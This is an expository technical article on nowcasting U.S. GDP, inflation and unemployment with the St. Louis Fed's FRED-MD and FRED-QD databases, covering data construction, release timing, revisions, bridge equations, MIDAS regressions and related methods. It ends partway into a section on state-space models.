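# Nowcasting and Forecasting U.S. GDP, Inflation and Unemployment with FRED-MD and FRED-QD

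## The two databases and the forecasting problem

FRED-MD and FRED-QD are free databases of U.S. economic statistics that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis updates every month. FRED-MD holds monthly series such as industrial production, payroll employment and consumer prices, while FRED-QD holds quarterly series, including gross domestic product (GDP). Both go back to 1959. Most of the series come from Federal Reserve Economic Data (FRED), the bank's general data service.

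Economists use the two databases to study the business cycle and, above all, to forecast. Official figures come out late. The Bureau of Economic Analysis published its first figure for GDP growth in July–September 2026, known as the advance estimate, on 29 October, four weeks after the quarter ended (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Until the advance estimate appears, economists have to infer how fast the economy is growing from employment, retail sales, factory output and other statistics that come out sooner. The result is a nowcast, an estimate for the current or just-ended period made before the official release. A forecast in the ordinary sense covers later quarters.

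Extrapolating past GDP growth takes almost no effort, so a forecaster needs to know how much accuracy the monthly data add beyond that. The same is true for inflation and unemployment.

### From the Stock–Watson datasets to FRED

Before FRED-MD, most researchers worked with some version of a dataset that the economists James Stock and Mark Watson had assembled. Michael McCracken of the St. Louis Fed and Serena Ng of Columbia University, who designed both FRED-MD and FRED-QD, trace that dataset's history in *FRED-MD* (2015). Stock and Watson's first version, from 1996, had 76 monthly series covering 1959 to 1993. They wanted the main monthly aggregates, the important leading indicators and a range of series with different statistical properties, all with definitions that stayed the same over time or that a simple splice could reconcile. By 2002 they had collected 215 series, of which 149 formed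 a panel without gaps.

An ordinary regression copes badly with 149 predictors, because a few hundred months of data cannot pin down that many coefficients. Stock and Watson therefore compressed the series into a handful of factors. A factor is a weighted combination of many series that captures movement they share. Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, a recent study that uses both databases, write the model in two lines:

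xₜ = Λfₜ + eₜ

yₜ₊ₕ = γ′fₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

In the first line, xₜ is the list of all predictors in period t, fₜ contains the few factors, Λ measures how strongly each series moves with each factor, and eₜ is the movement specific to each series. In the second, yₜ₊ₕ is the target h periods later, γ contains the coefficients on the factors, and εₜ₊ₕ is the part of the target that the factors don't explain. The forecaster estimates one coefficient per factor instead of one per series. Economists call this diffusion index forecasting.

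A version with 132 series, ending in 2003, became known as the Stock–Watson dataset. Researchers drew most of it from a commercial database whose licence forbade redistribution, so they often could not post the data that journals ask for. Updating it also took judgement. When McCracken and Ng extended one version by 24 months, to the end of 2013, some series had changed names, the housing series now started later, and they had to build real consumption and the help-wanted index from several sources. Two people updating the dataset could end up with different data, so their forecasts could differ even if they used the same methods.

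With FRED-MD, the St. Louis Fed's data desk took over the work of maintaining the data for all users. The 2015 version had 134 series, 19 of which needed adjustment, mostly splicing. For example, the long series of factory orders combine figures from two industrial classifications, and the oil price series joins one that ended in July 2013 to a related one.

But FRED-MD did not include GDP, an omission that *FRED-QD* (McCracken and Ng, 2021) calls a "glaring weakness". McCracken and Ng modelled the quarterly database on a 200-series dataset that Stock and Watson had used to study the recession of 2007–09. FRED-QD contained 248 series, including nearly all of theirs. Many of the additions describe business balance sheets, because finance played such a large part in that recession.

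Both databases have shrunk since. The St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD* lists one addition in 2015, an index of stock-market volatility, and seven removals in June 2016, taking the count from 134 to 128. The bank dropped a money measure in 2021 and a share-price index in 2024, leaving 126. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-QD*, the quarterly file lost its versions of the same two series and one other money series, leaving 245. The *FRED-MD* and *FRED-QD* documentation pages for macroforecast, a forecasting software package, confirm both totals for the April 2026 files.

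The 2016 removals matter most for nowcasting. The Institute for Supply Management asked for the removal of the seven series, which came from its surveys of purchasing managers. Those surveys come out within days of the end of the month, earlier than almost any official statistic, but someone who uses only FRED-MD does not have them.

### What the files contain

Each database is a plain table in csv format, with a column for every series and a row for every month or quarter. The April 2026 FRED-MD file has 807 monthly rows, from January 1959 to March 2026. macroforecast gives these groups:

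| FRED-MD group | Series | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 | Industrial production |
| Labor market | 31 | Unemployment rate |
| Housing | 10 | Housing starts |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 10 | Retail sales |
| Money and credit | 13 | M2 money stock |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | 10-year Treasury rate |
| Prices | 20 | Consumer price index |
| Stock market | 4 | S&P 500 |

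FRED-QD has 14 groups. The largest are employment and unemployment (50 series), prices (48) and the national accounts (23), which include GDP and its components. Household and non-household balance sheets add 22 series with no real counterpart in FRED-MD. The other groups cover industrial production, housing, inventories and orders, earnings and productivity, interest rates, money and credit, exchange rates, stock markets, and a small group of other series, such as consumer sentiment and policy uncertainty.

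Many FRED-QD columns are quarterly averages of monthly series, but a series in one file can differ from its namesake in the other. Retail sales and the price of oil are in current dollars in FRED-MD, but the bank has already adjusted them for inflation in FRED-QD. FRED-QD also has an extra row above the data, with a 1 for each series that Stock and Watson used to estimate factors. GDP and total payroll employment have a 0 in that row, but many of their components have a 1.

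The remaining header row, which appears in both files, holds the transformation codes. Most forecasting models need stationary series, whose average and variability stay roughly constant over time. GDP and the price level are not stationary because both trend upward. The files contain the untransformed values, and each code gives a recommended transformation, such as differencing the series or taking its logarithm. In the formulas below, Δ means the change from the previous period and Δ² means the change in that change.

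| Code | Formula | Series in FRED-MD | Series in FRED-QD | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xₜ | 11 | 22 | Weekly hours in manufacturing |
| 2 | Δxₜ | 19 | 32 | Unemployment rate |
| 3 | Δ²xₜ | 0 | 0 | None at present |
| 4 | log xₜ | 10 | 0 | Housing starts (FRED-MD) |
| 5 | Δ log xₜ | 52 | 140 | Industrial production; real GDP |
| 6 | Δ² log xₜ | 33 | 50 | Consumer price index |
| 7 | Δ(xₜ/xₜ₋₁ − 1) | 1 | 1 | Nonborrowed bank reserves |

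Code 6 is the least intuitive. Suppose a price index rises from 300 to 301 and then to 302.5. Its logarithm rises by 0.33 percent in the first month and 0.50 percent in the second. Code 5 would give those two inflation rates, while code 6 gives the difference between them, about 0.16 percentage points. A model that uses the recommended code therefore includes the change in inflation but not its level. Users can override the codes, and McCracken and Ng found that the choice can contribute substantially to forecast accuracy. The recommended codes also differ between the two files for some series. Housing starts, for example, have code 4 in FRED-MD and code 5 in FRED-QD, so they enter as a level in the first and a growth rate in the second.

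### The three targets

GDP growth here means the growth of real GDP, after removing price changes, from one quarter to the next at an annual rate. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton computes it as

gₜ = 400 × (log GDPₜ − log GDPₜ₋₁)

The factor of 400 turns a quarterly change into percent per year, while the official rate compounds the quarterly change over four quarters. The two rates are close in ordinary times. The official advance figure for the third quarter of 2026, 3.4 percent, corresponds to 3.3 percent by the formula. The gap widens in a severe slump, when an official −10 percent becomes −10.5 percent.

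Inflation uses the same formula with a price index in place of GDP. Three indexes are common. The consumer price index (CPI) tracks what urban consumers pay. The price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE) covers consumer spending as the national accounts define it. The GDP deflator covers everything the economy produces. The three can move differently, and inflation measured by a single index can swing widely between quarters. For example, PCE inflation fell from 5.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 2.1 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' advance figures.

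The unemployment target is the simplest, the average of the three monthly unemployment rates, in percent.

These definitions make nowcasting quite different from one target to the next. The government publishes the unemployment rate, the CPI and the PCE index every month, so halfway through a quarter some of the monthly figures for that quarter are already public. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), for instance, reported that PCE prices fell 0.1 percent in June 2026 and rose 0.2 percent in July. The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in both July and August 2026, so a nowcaster with those figures had to forecast only the September rate, which makes up one third of the third-quarter average. Even a jump to 4.3 percent in September would have lifted that average only to 4.17 percent.

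GDP and its deflator have no official monthly figures. July's unemployment rate is part of the third-quarter average, but no monthly indicator is part of quarterly GDP growth in the same way. The forecaster has to estimate the relation between the indicators and GDP from past quarters, and that relation can be weak or change over time.

### One quarter in the release calendar

FRED-QD has no data on the quarter in progress. The St. Louis Fed makes a new file on the last business day of each month, but McCracken and Ng explain that it adds a quarter only after the first month of the next one. The January, February and March 2019 files all ended with the fourth quarter of 2018, and the first quarter of 2019 appeared in April. By then the advance estimate of GDP is normally out. Forecasters can therefore take the history of the target from FRED-QD, but they need monthly data for the current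 quarter.

The third quarter of 2026 shows how those data accumulate. Almost all the data released in July were for earlier months. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Release Schedule* lists May's trade figures for 7 July and the advance estimate of second-quarter GDP for 30 July. For July itself, a forecaster had little more than market data, such as interest rates and share prices, and weekly claims for unemployment benefits.

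Hard data began to come out in August. The July jobs report put unemployment at 4.1 percent, below the 4.3 percent economists had expected, according to Fox Business' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in July* (2026). July's CPI followed, and data on income and spending came out late in the month. Consumer spending rose only 0.2 percent in July before adjusting for prices and was flat after adjustment.

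The Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled July's job openings for release on 1 September, and July's trade figures followed on 3 September. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), dated 4 September, showed that payrolls grew by 162,000 in August. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, August 2026* (2026), released on 30 September, showed consumer spending up 0.9 percent. Anyone who had read July's flat spending as the start of a weak quarter now had reason to revise the nowcast upward.

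The Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled September's jobs report for 2 October, consumer prices for the 14th and producer prices for the 15th. The Bureau of Economic Analysis released August's trade figures on the 6th. The Federal Reserve publishes the money stock on the fourth Tuesday of the month, which was the 27th (Federal Reserve, 2026). September's income and spending figures did not come out until the 29th, the same day as GDP.

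| Months of the quarter available on | Unemployment | CPI | Income, spending, PCE prices | Trade | Job openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | None | None | None | None | None |
| 31 August | July | July | July | None | None |
| 30 September | July, August | July, August | July, August | July | July, August |
| 28 October | All three | All three | July, August | July, August | July, August |

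On the eve of the release, unemployment and CPI inflation for the quarter were therefore already known, and PCE inflation was missing only one month of data. GDP was still uncertain because inventories are among the last monthly series to be published, and Econbrowser attributes the big difference between second- and third-quarter growth to them. In the April 2026 FRED-MD file, for example, data on total business inventories ended in February, while most series ran through March.

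Forecasters who use the ready-made monthly files face one more delay. Each FRED-MD file ends with the month before the one in its name, even for interest rates. The July 2026 file has no data for the third quarter, the August file includes July, and the September file includes July and August. The October file is the first to include September, but it came out on October 30, the last business day of the month and one day after the advance estimate. Anyone who wanted to use September's payrolls in a nowcast of third-quarter GDP had to get them directly from FRED. A test built on the month-end files therefore gives a model somewhat less information than a forecaster had just before the release.

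Release dates can slip. After the government shutdown of October–November 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis published *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) on 20 February 2026 instead of 29 January.

### The ragged edge

Statistics come out on different days, so the last rows of any file are incomplete. Forecasters call this uneven end the ragged edge. In the April 2026 FRED-MD file, 10 of the 126 series had no value for March, including job vacancies, business inventories, real manufacturing and trade sales, and several measures of consumer credit.

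FRED-QD has the same problem on a regular three-month cycle. Its July, August and September 2019 files lacked 41, 18 and 0 values for the second quarter of that year. McCracken and Ng explain that productivity and labor costs take more than a month to appear, so the first file to include a quarter lacks them, and that the Financial Accounts, which supply the balance-sheet series, take more than two months. In the catalogue that macroforecast compiled from the April 2026 file, 41 series again have no value for the quarter just ended, but GDP does have one.

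The crude remedy is to cut the panel back to the last complete month. In the April 2026 FRED-MD file, that would discard 116 March values because 10 were missing. McCracken and Ng's procedure keeps the 116 values and uses them to estimate the missing ones. It first puts every series on a common scale and sets each missing value to that series' average. It then estimates the factors, replaces each missing value with the one the factors imply, and repeats these two steps until the factors stop changing.

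### Vintages and revisions

Official statistics also change after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of growth in that quarter to 4.3 percent, four weeks after the advance estimate of 3.4 percent. Datasets downloaded on 30 October and 30 November therefore contain different growth figures for the same quarter. Each is a vintage, a dataset exactly as it stood on a given date. Revised data are the latest published values, including all later corrections.

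A forecasting method can be tested on past data in two ways. In a real-time test, each forecast uses only the vintage available on its date. A pseudo-out-of-sample test also forecasts each period from earlier observations only, but takes those observations from revised data. Revised data can include corrections that nobody had at the time, so this test can overstate the method's accuracy.

Real-time tests require archived data. The St. Louis Fed's *Archival FRED* supplies old versions of individual series by date, and its *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers complete past files, starting in August 1999 for the monthly database and May 2018 for the quarterly one. The archived files can still change. When the bank dropped the share-price index in 2024, it also deleted the series from every past vintage.

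### Measuring accuracy

A forecast error means little on its own, so researchers compare a model with a simple benchmark. The usual one is an autoregression, or AR benchmark, which uses only the target's own past values. With a single lag it is

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where c and φ are numbers estimated from past data and εₜ is the part that the equation leaves unexplained. Suppose c is 2.0 and φ is 0.3. Growth of 2.2 percent in the second quarter then gives a forecast of 2.0 + 0.3 × 2.2, about 2.7 percent, for the third. Feeding that result back in gives 2.8 for the fourth, and further steps settle near 2.9, the long-run average that these two coefficients imply. No payroll report or retail figure ever enters.

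The standard measure of forecast accuracy is the root-mean-squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. The relative RMSE is the model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, and a value below 1 means that the model was more accurate than the benchmark.

Suppose a model's forecasts of GDP growth miss by 1, 1, 2 and 1 percentage points over four quarters, while the AR benchmark's miss by 1, 0.5, 4 and 1. The model's squared errors average 1.75, so its RMSE is 1.32. The benchmark's average 4.56, so its RMSE is 2.14. The relative RMSE is 1.32/2.14, or 0.62, which is a 38 percent reduction. Some papers instead report the ratio of mean squared errors, which is 0.38 for the same forecasts. That looks like a much larger improvement, but it describes the same difference in accuracy.

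Without the third quarter, which has the large errors, the model's RMSE is 1.00 and the benchmark's is 0.87. The relative RMSE rises to 1.15, so the model is now less accurate than the benchmark. Squaring gives large errors so much weight that a single recession quarter can determine which forecast has the lower RMSE, so a relative RMSE is hard to interpret without knowing which quarters it covers.

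A nowcast's measured error also depends on which GDP release it is compared with. A nowcast of 3.0 percent growth for the third quarter of 2026 missed the advance estimate by 0.4 percentage points and the second estimate by 1.3.

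## Regressions that link monthly data to a quarterly target

The simplest way to use a monthly indicator in a quarterly regression is to average its three months:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁x̄ₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is GDP growth in quarter t, x̄ₜ is the indicator's average over that quarter, β₀ and β₁ are coefficients, and εₜ is the error. This regression can use the averaged series in FRED-QD directly.

Averaging monthly data over a quarter discards the order of the months. Suppose an index of industrial production is 100, 100 and 103 in the three months of one quarter, and 101 in every month of another. Both quarters average 101. The order may matter little for GDP in the same quarter, because GDP also covers all three months, but it matters a lot for the next quarter. If production stays at its last level, the next quarter's average rises 2 percent to 103 in the first case and stays at 101 in the second.

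Averaging also gives the three months the same coefficient. If GDP growth depends more on some months than on others, the differences between the months end up in the error term and distort the estimate of β₁ whenever they are correlated with the average. *MIDAS and bridge equations* (Schumacher, 2014) describes this as omitted-variable bias. The bias need not be large. *Forecasting with Mixed Frequencies* (Armesto, Engemann and Owyang, 2010) found that averaging had no discernible disadvantage in some cases, and that modelling the monthly flow of data was more useful for forecasts made within the quarter.

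Within the quarter, averaging has a more basic problem: until the third month comes out, there is no average to put into the regression.

### Bridge equations

A bridge equation gets around this by forecasting the missing months first. In late May, for example, a nowcast of second-quarter GDP growth can use April's industrial production, but the May and June figures have not come out. The numbers below are invented.

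The first step is to forecast the indicator's monthly growth, usually with an autoregression of the same form as the AR benchmark. Suppose the constant is 0.1, the coefficient on the previous month's growth is 0.5 and production grew 0.6 percent in April. The forecast for May is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 percent, and using that forecast in the same equation gives 0.3 percent for June.

The second step turns monthly growth into quarterly growth. For a monthly indicator, the change from one quarter's average level to the next involves five monthly growth rates:

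Xₜ = (x₋₁ + 2x₀ + 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃) / 3

Xₜ is the indicator's growth from quarter to quarter. x₁, x₂ and x₃ are its growth rates in the three months of the quarter, and x₋₁ and x₀ are those of the last two months of the previous quarter. April has the largest weight because growth in April raises the level of production in all three months of the second quarter, while growth in June raises it only in June. If production grew 0.1 percent in February and 0.4 percent in March, then

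Xₜ = (0.1 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 1.27 percent.

The third step is the quarterly regression, which the forecaster has estimated on past quarters with complete data:

yₜ = β₀ + ρyₜ₋₁ + β₁Xₜ + εₜ

The coefficient ρ multiplies last quarter's GDP growth. With β₀ = 1.0, ρ = 0.2, β₁ = 1.0 and first-quarter growth of 2.0 percent, the nowcast is 1.0 + 0.4 + 1.27, or about 2.7 percent.

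February, March and April carry six of the nine units of weight in the second step, so two thirds of the weight is on actual data when only one month of the quarter has been published.

Data released in mid-June show that production fell 0.2 percent in May. The forecast for June drops to zero, which lowers Xₜ to 0.77 percent and the nowcast to about 2.2 percent. The forecaster can divide the nowcast's decline exactly into 0.4 percentage points from May's shortfall and 0.1 from the weaker forecast for June. Central banks use bridge equations widely, which Schumacher attributes to their transparency and simple estimation. GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's published nowcast, applies them to components of GDP.

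The aggregation step depends on the series. It is the same for payroll employment as for production, but for the unemployment rate it is a simple average of the quarter's three months. Many bridge equations also include the indicator's values from earlier quarters.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, an autoregression uses only the indicator's own past, even though May's payrolls come out before May's industrial production and would help predict it. Second, the weights 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 come from the arithmetic of growth rates, so they are right for measuring the growth of industrial production, but other weights might predict GDP better.

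### MIDAS and the Almon weights

Mixed-data sampling, or MIDAS, estimates the weights from the data and skips the forecast of the missing months. Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004), in *The MIDAS Touch*, introduced these regressions, and the early applications were in finance, where the predictors are often daily. For a quarterly target and one monthly indicator, the equation is

yₜ = β₀ + ρyₜ₋₁ + β₁ Σₖ bₖmₖ + εₜ

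where m₀ is the indicator's latest available value, m₁ the value a month earlier, and so on back to mₖ with k = K. The bₖ are weights that add up to one, and β₁ measures the effect of the weighted sum on GDP growth. In the late-May example, m₀ is April, m₁ is March and m₂ is February. May and June do not appear anywhere.

If every bₖ were a separate coefficient, a year of monthly data would use up twelve of them for a single indicator. MIDAS instead makes the weights follow a curve. The most popular curve is the exponential Almon lag:

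bₖ = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σⱼ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²)

The numerator depends on how many months back the observation lies, k, and on two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, which set the shape of the curve. The denominator adds up the numerators for all the months, j = 0 to K, so that the weights sum to one. Two parameters can produce quite different patterns, as these examples with six months show:

| θ₁, θ₂ | Latest month | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back | 4 back | 5 back |
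|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| −0.5, 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1, −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row is plain averaging, which some papers call a "bridge model", a narrower meaning than the one used here. The curve can also approximate the fixed weights of a bridge equation. With five months, θ₁ = 1.6 and θ₂ = −0.4 give weights of 0.07, 0.24, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.07, while the bridge weights 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.11, 0.22, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.11.

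However long the window, the indicator needs just three parameters: θ₁, θ₂ and β₁. Schumacher's formulas give the following counts, leaving out the constant and lagged GDP, with the number of monthly growth rates in the equation at the top:

| Method | 5 months | 11 months | 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge equation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| MIDAS with Almon weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A free coefficient on every month | 5 | 11 | 17 |

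MIDAS uses fewer parameters than a bridge equation only when the window is long. With a short window it uses more, and the reason to prefer it would be that the estimated weights fit better.

Because an exponential is always positive, this curve gives all the weights the same sign. If strong retail sales in one month tend to reduce sales in the next, the best weights might be positive for one month and negative for the other, and the curve cannot produce them. Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006), in *MIDAS Regressions*, studied several other lag structures. Estimation is also harder because θ₁ and θ₂ are inside an exponential. Ordinary least squares does not work, so the computer has to search for the best values step by step, and the result can depend on where the search starts.

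Schumacher compared MIDAS and bridge equations on euro-area GDP, using about 70 monthly indicators with a separate equation for each. He used revised data but reproduced the gaps caused by publication delays. For nowcasts made in the last month of the quarter in 2008–09, the median ratio of mean squared error to that of an AR benchmark was 0.68 for both methods. In 2010–13 it was 1.25 for MIDAS and 1.75 for bridge equations, so the typical indicator gave less accurate nowcasts than the benchmark. The benchmark had become much harder to beat, as its mean squared error had fallen from 2.26 to 0.10. Neither method won consistently across indicators and periods, and the choice of indicator mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

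### Leaving every lag free

With monthly and quarterly data, the forecaster may not need a curve. Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2011), in *U-MIDAS*, studied the unrestricted version, which gives each month its own coefficient:

yₜ = β₀ + ρyₜ₋₁ + d₀m₀ + d₁m₁ + … + εₜ

The coefficients d₀, d₁ and so on can take any value, and ordinary least squares estimates them directly. A bridge equation and an Almon curve are special cases in which the coefficients have to follow a set pattern. The unrestricted equation therefore fits past data at least as well as either of them when they use the same months. It can still forecast worse, because it has more coefficients to estimate and each estimate is less precise.

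Foroni and her co-authors measured this trade-off with simulated data. For each setting, they generated a target and an indicator 500 times, each time estimating both kinds of MIDAS on 100 quarters and forecasting the next 50. When the series were highly persistent and the indicator was monthly, the unrestricted version's mean squared error was 8 to 9 percent lower on average, or roughly 4 to 5 percent lower in RMSE. Its mean squared error was 7 to 9 percent higher with a weekly indicator and 22 to 24 percent higher with a daily one. A daily equation could have some 90 lags, nearly as many as the quarters in the estimation sample. When the series had little persistence, the choice made almost no difference.

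More surprisingly, free coefficients also did better with monthly data when the artificial target followed an Almon curve. Foroni and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the step-by-step search is difficult. But these monthly equations covered only a few months of lags, so the result does not carry over to an equation with a year or more of monthly data.

The advantage disappears on actual U.S. GDP growth. The same paper tried the ten components of the Conference Board's leading index, one at a time, for 1985 to early 2011. The ratio of the unrestricted version's mean squared error to the Almon version's averaged 0.98, 1.00 and 1.01 at the three monthly nowcast dates. The unrestricted version did better with building permits at every date, and the Almon version did slightly better with orders for consumer goods. The published paper, *Unrestricted mixed data sampling (MIDAS)*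 (2015), is more favourable, reporting that the unrestricted version's good performance for small differences in frequency holds up on U.S. and euro-area GDP.

Free coefficients are a sensible default for one or two monthly indicators with about six months of lags, mostly because they are easy to estimate. Weighting curves make more sense for weekly or daily data, long windows, or many indicators, though with many indicators a curve alone is not enough.

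### More than a hundred indicators

An unrestricted equation with twelve months of each of the 126 series in FRED-MD has 1,512 coefficients, and one with Almon weights has 378. FRED-QD contains only about 270 quarters of GDP growth, too few for least squares to estimate either set uniquely. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2020), in *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting*, point out that even 35 indicators are too many, since with twelve monthly lags each they need 420 coefficients.

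Their method has two parts. The first replaces the exponential curve with a sum of simple curves:

ω(u) ≈ β₁w₁(u) + β₂w₂(u) + … + β_L w_L(u)

Here u is a month's position in the window, from 0 for the latest to 1 for the far end, and ω(u) is the weight on that month. The w's are curves that the forecaster chooses in advance, L is the number of curves, and the β's are coefficients to estimate. Forecasters often use the Legendre polynomials, which start with a constant, a straight line and a parabola. The constant gives every month the same weight, the line shifts weight towards newer or older months, and the parabola lets the middle of the window have more or less weight than its ends.

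Because the curves are fixed, the forecaster can calculate each weighted sum of an indicator's monthly values beforehand and treat it as an ordinary variable. With four curves, twelve monthly values are reduced to four variables. The weights can now change sign, and the forecaster no longer has to search for starting values. Using all of FRED-MD still means estimating 504 coefficients.

The second part is a penalty, the sparse-group LASSO. Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest squared errors, but this method adds a charge for using coefficients at all. It minimises

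(1/T) Σₜ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² + 2λΩ(b)

where

Ω(b) = α Σᵢ |bᵢ| + (1 − α) Σ_G √(Σᵢ∈G bᵢ²)

T is the number of quarters, ŷₜ is the fitted value for quarter t, b is the list of all coefficients bᵢ, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. In the second line, the first term is the ordinary LASSO penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The second term puts each indicator's coefficients in one group, G, and adds up the sizes of the groups. A group's size is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. This term can remove a whole indicator at once. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the two terms.

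Suppose, for example, that α = 0.5 and two coefficients are 3 and 4. If both belong to payrolls, the first term is 3 + 4 = 7 and the second is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the penalty is 6. If one belongs to payrolls and the other to housing starts, the second term is also 3 + 4 = 7, so the penalty is 7. Refining the weights on an indicator already in the equation therefore adds less to the penalty than bringing in another indicator. The ordinary LASSO penalty is 7 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which coefficients belong to the same series.

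Users normally choose λ and α by cross-validation. They leave out one block of quarters at a time, estimate the equation on the rest, and keep the values that give the most accurate predictions for the omitted blocks.

#### Adding factors

The sparse-group LASSO works best if a fairly small number of indicators carries most of the information. That assumption is debatable for FRED-MD, because nearly all indicators worsen together in a recession and the useful signal may be their common movement rather than any particular series. Factors capture that movement but can miss information specific to one indicator.

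Beyhum and Striaukas (2024), in *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting*, put both into one equation:

yₜ = ρ₀ + Σⱼ ρⱼyₜ₋ⱼ + zₜ′a + xₜ′β + fₜ′γ + εₜ

The ρ's are the constant and the coefficients on past GDP growth. zₜ contains weekly financial indicators, xₜ monthly economic indicators and fₜ the factors, while a, β and γ are their coefficients. The application has 76 monthly series from FRED-MD and 36 weekly ones. With six months of data for each series, there are 1,392 lags at the end of a quarter. Four Legendre curves per series reduce these to 448 variables. Beyhum and Striaukas then extract the factors from the monthly variables and estimate the equation with the sparse-group penalty.

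The penalty applies to past GDP growth and the individual indicators but not to the factors. The factors can therefore capture the common movement without being penalized, and an indicator such as payrolls stays in the equation only if it adds enough information beyond that movement. Tests on archived vintages, covered later, show when the addition helps.

#### A nonlinear version

All the equations so far are linear: a fall in payrolls twice as large lowers the nowcast by twice as much. Hauzenberger, Marcellino and colleagues (2024), in *Nowcasting with Mixed Frequency Data Using Gaussian Processes*, drop that restriction. They write

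yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ

where xₜ contains past GDP growth and the MIDAS-weighted indicators, and f is an unknown function. Instead of choosing a formula for f, they assume that quarters with similar data have similar values of f. A Gaussian process expresses this as a covariance between any two quarters t and s:

k(xₜ, xₛ) = ξ exp(−½ℓ Σᵢ (xₜ,ᵢ − xₛ,ᵢ)²)

The sum over predictors i is the squared distance between the two quarters' predictors. ξ sets how much f can vary overall, and ℓ sets how fast the similarity fades with distance. When ξ and ℓ both equal 1, the covariance between two quarters is 0.61 at a squared distance of 1 and 0.14 at a squared distance of 4.

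The nowcast is then a weighted sum of past GDP growth:

ŷ = k*′ (K + Σ)⁻¹ y

Here k* lists the covariances between the current quarter and each past quarter, K contains the covariances among the past quarters, Σ contains the error variances, and y lists the past growth rates. Past quarters that resemble the current one get more weight, and the inverse matrix adjusts for noise and for past quarters that resemble each other.

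The matrix has one row per quarter however many indicators there are, so adding indicators hardly slows the calculation. The MIDAS weights determine which months count when the method compares two quarters. A drawback of the formula is that if the current data resemble no earlier quarter, all the covariances in k* are close to zero and the nowcast returns to average growth. The tests on revised data assess whether the extra flexibility improves forecasts.

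### A separate equation for each date and horizon

The MIDAS equation for late May relates second-quarter growth to April and earlier months. By mid-June, the figure for May is out and the latest month is the second of the quarter instead of the first, so the forecaster has to estimate another equation. For every past quarter, the new equation uses only the months that would have been available at the same stage. Economists call this direct forecasting. Beyhum and Striaukas, for example, estimate separate equations for nowcasts two months before the end of the quarter, one month before and at the end, using four, five and six months of each monthly series, respectively.

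Each later quarter also needs its own equations. Forecasting GDP growth for the current quarter and the next four, with monthly updates, takes 15 equations. Doing the same for inflation and unemployment brings the total to 45. The bridge approach needs only one quarterly regression per target and one monthly equation per indicator, and the forecaster runs these forward as far as necessary.

Simple regressions take little computing time. The bigger drawback is that successive nowcasts come from different equations. In the bridge example, the forecaster could attribute the whole drop from 2.7 to 2.2 percent to May's production figure. With direct forecasting, the coefficients on the April and March figures also change, so part of any revision doesn't come from the new data. Nothing keeps the 15 forecasts consistent with each other, either.

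Direct forecasting does not depend on a good model of the indicator because it skips the month-by-month forecasts that a bridge equation uses. If the bridge equation's monthly autoregression is wrong, its errors build up with each step forward. Schumacher notes that the step-by-step approach should be more accurate when the autoregression is right.

His euro-area tests include a hybrid version of MIDAS that keeps the estimated weights but fills in missing months with an autoregression. For nowcasts in the first month of the quarter, the two methods did about equally well in 2008–09, with median ratios of mean squared error to the AR benchmark of 0.65 for direct MIDAS and 0.67 for the hybrid. In 2010–13 the ratios were 1.75 for direct MIDAS and 1.03 for the hybrid. Each equation had only 96 months of data, or 32 quarters, so the short sample may explain part of the direct method's poor results.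 Still, the gap is large, and it appears early in the quarter, when most of the months are missing.

Some forecasters avoid the choice by building one monthly model of all the series, including GDP, and using the Kalman filter to update it with each release. They need no separate equations, but they must specify how every series evolves from month to month.

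## Models that treat quarterly figures as partly observed monthly ones

The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes GDP quarterly, but production, spending and hiring go on every month. State-space models therefore assume that GDP has an unobserved value for each month and that the official quarterly figure is the average of that quarter's three monthly values. In a monthly table, the GDP column has numbers for March, June, September and December and blanks for the other months.

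A state-space model has two kinds of equation. Transition equations describe how the unobserved quantities, called states, change from month to month. Measurement equations link the states to the published figures.

### From monthly to quarterly growth

Mariano and Murasawa (2000), in *A New Coincident Index of Business Cycles*, derived the link between monthly and quarterly growth that many of these models use. Let Y*ₜ be GDP in month t, at an annual rate, and let Yₜ be GDP in the quarter that ends in month t. The starting point is

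log Yₜ = (log Y*ₜ + log Y*ₜ₋₁ + log Y*ₜ₋₂) / 3

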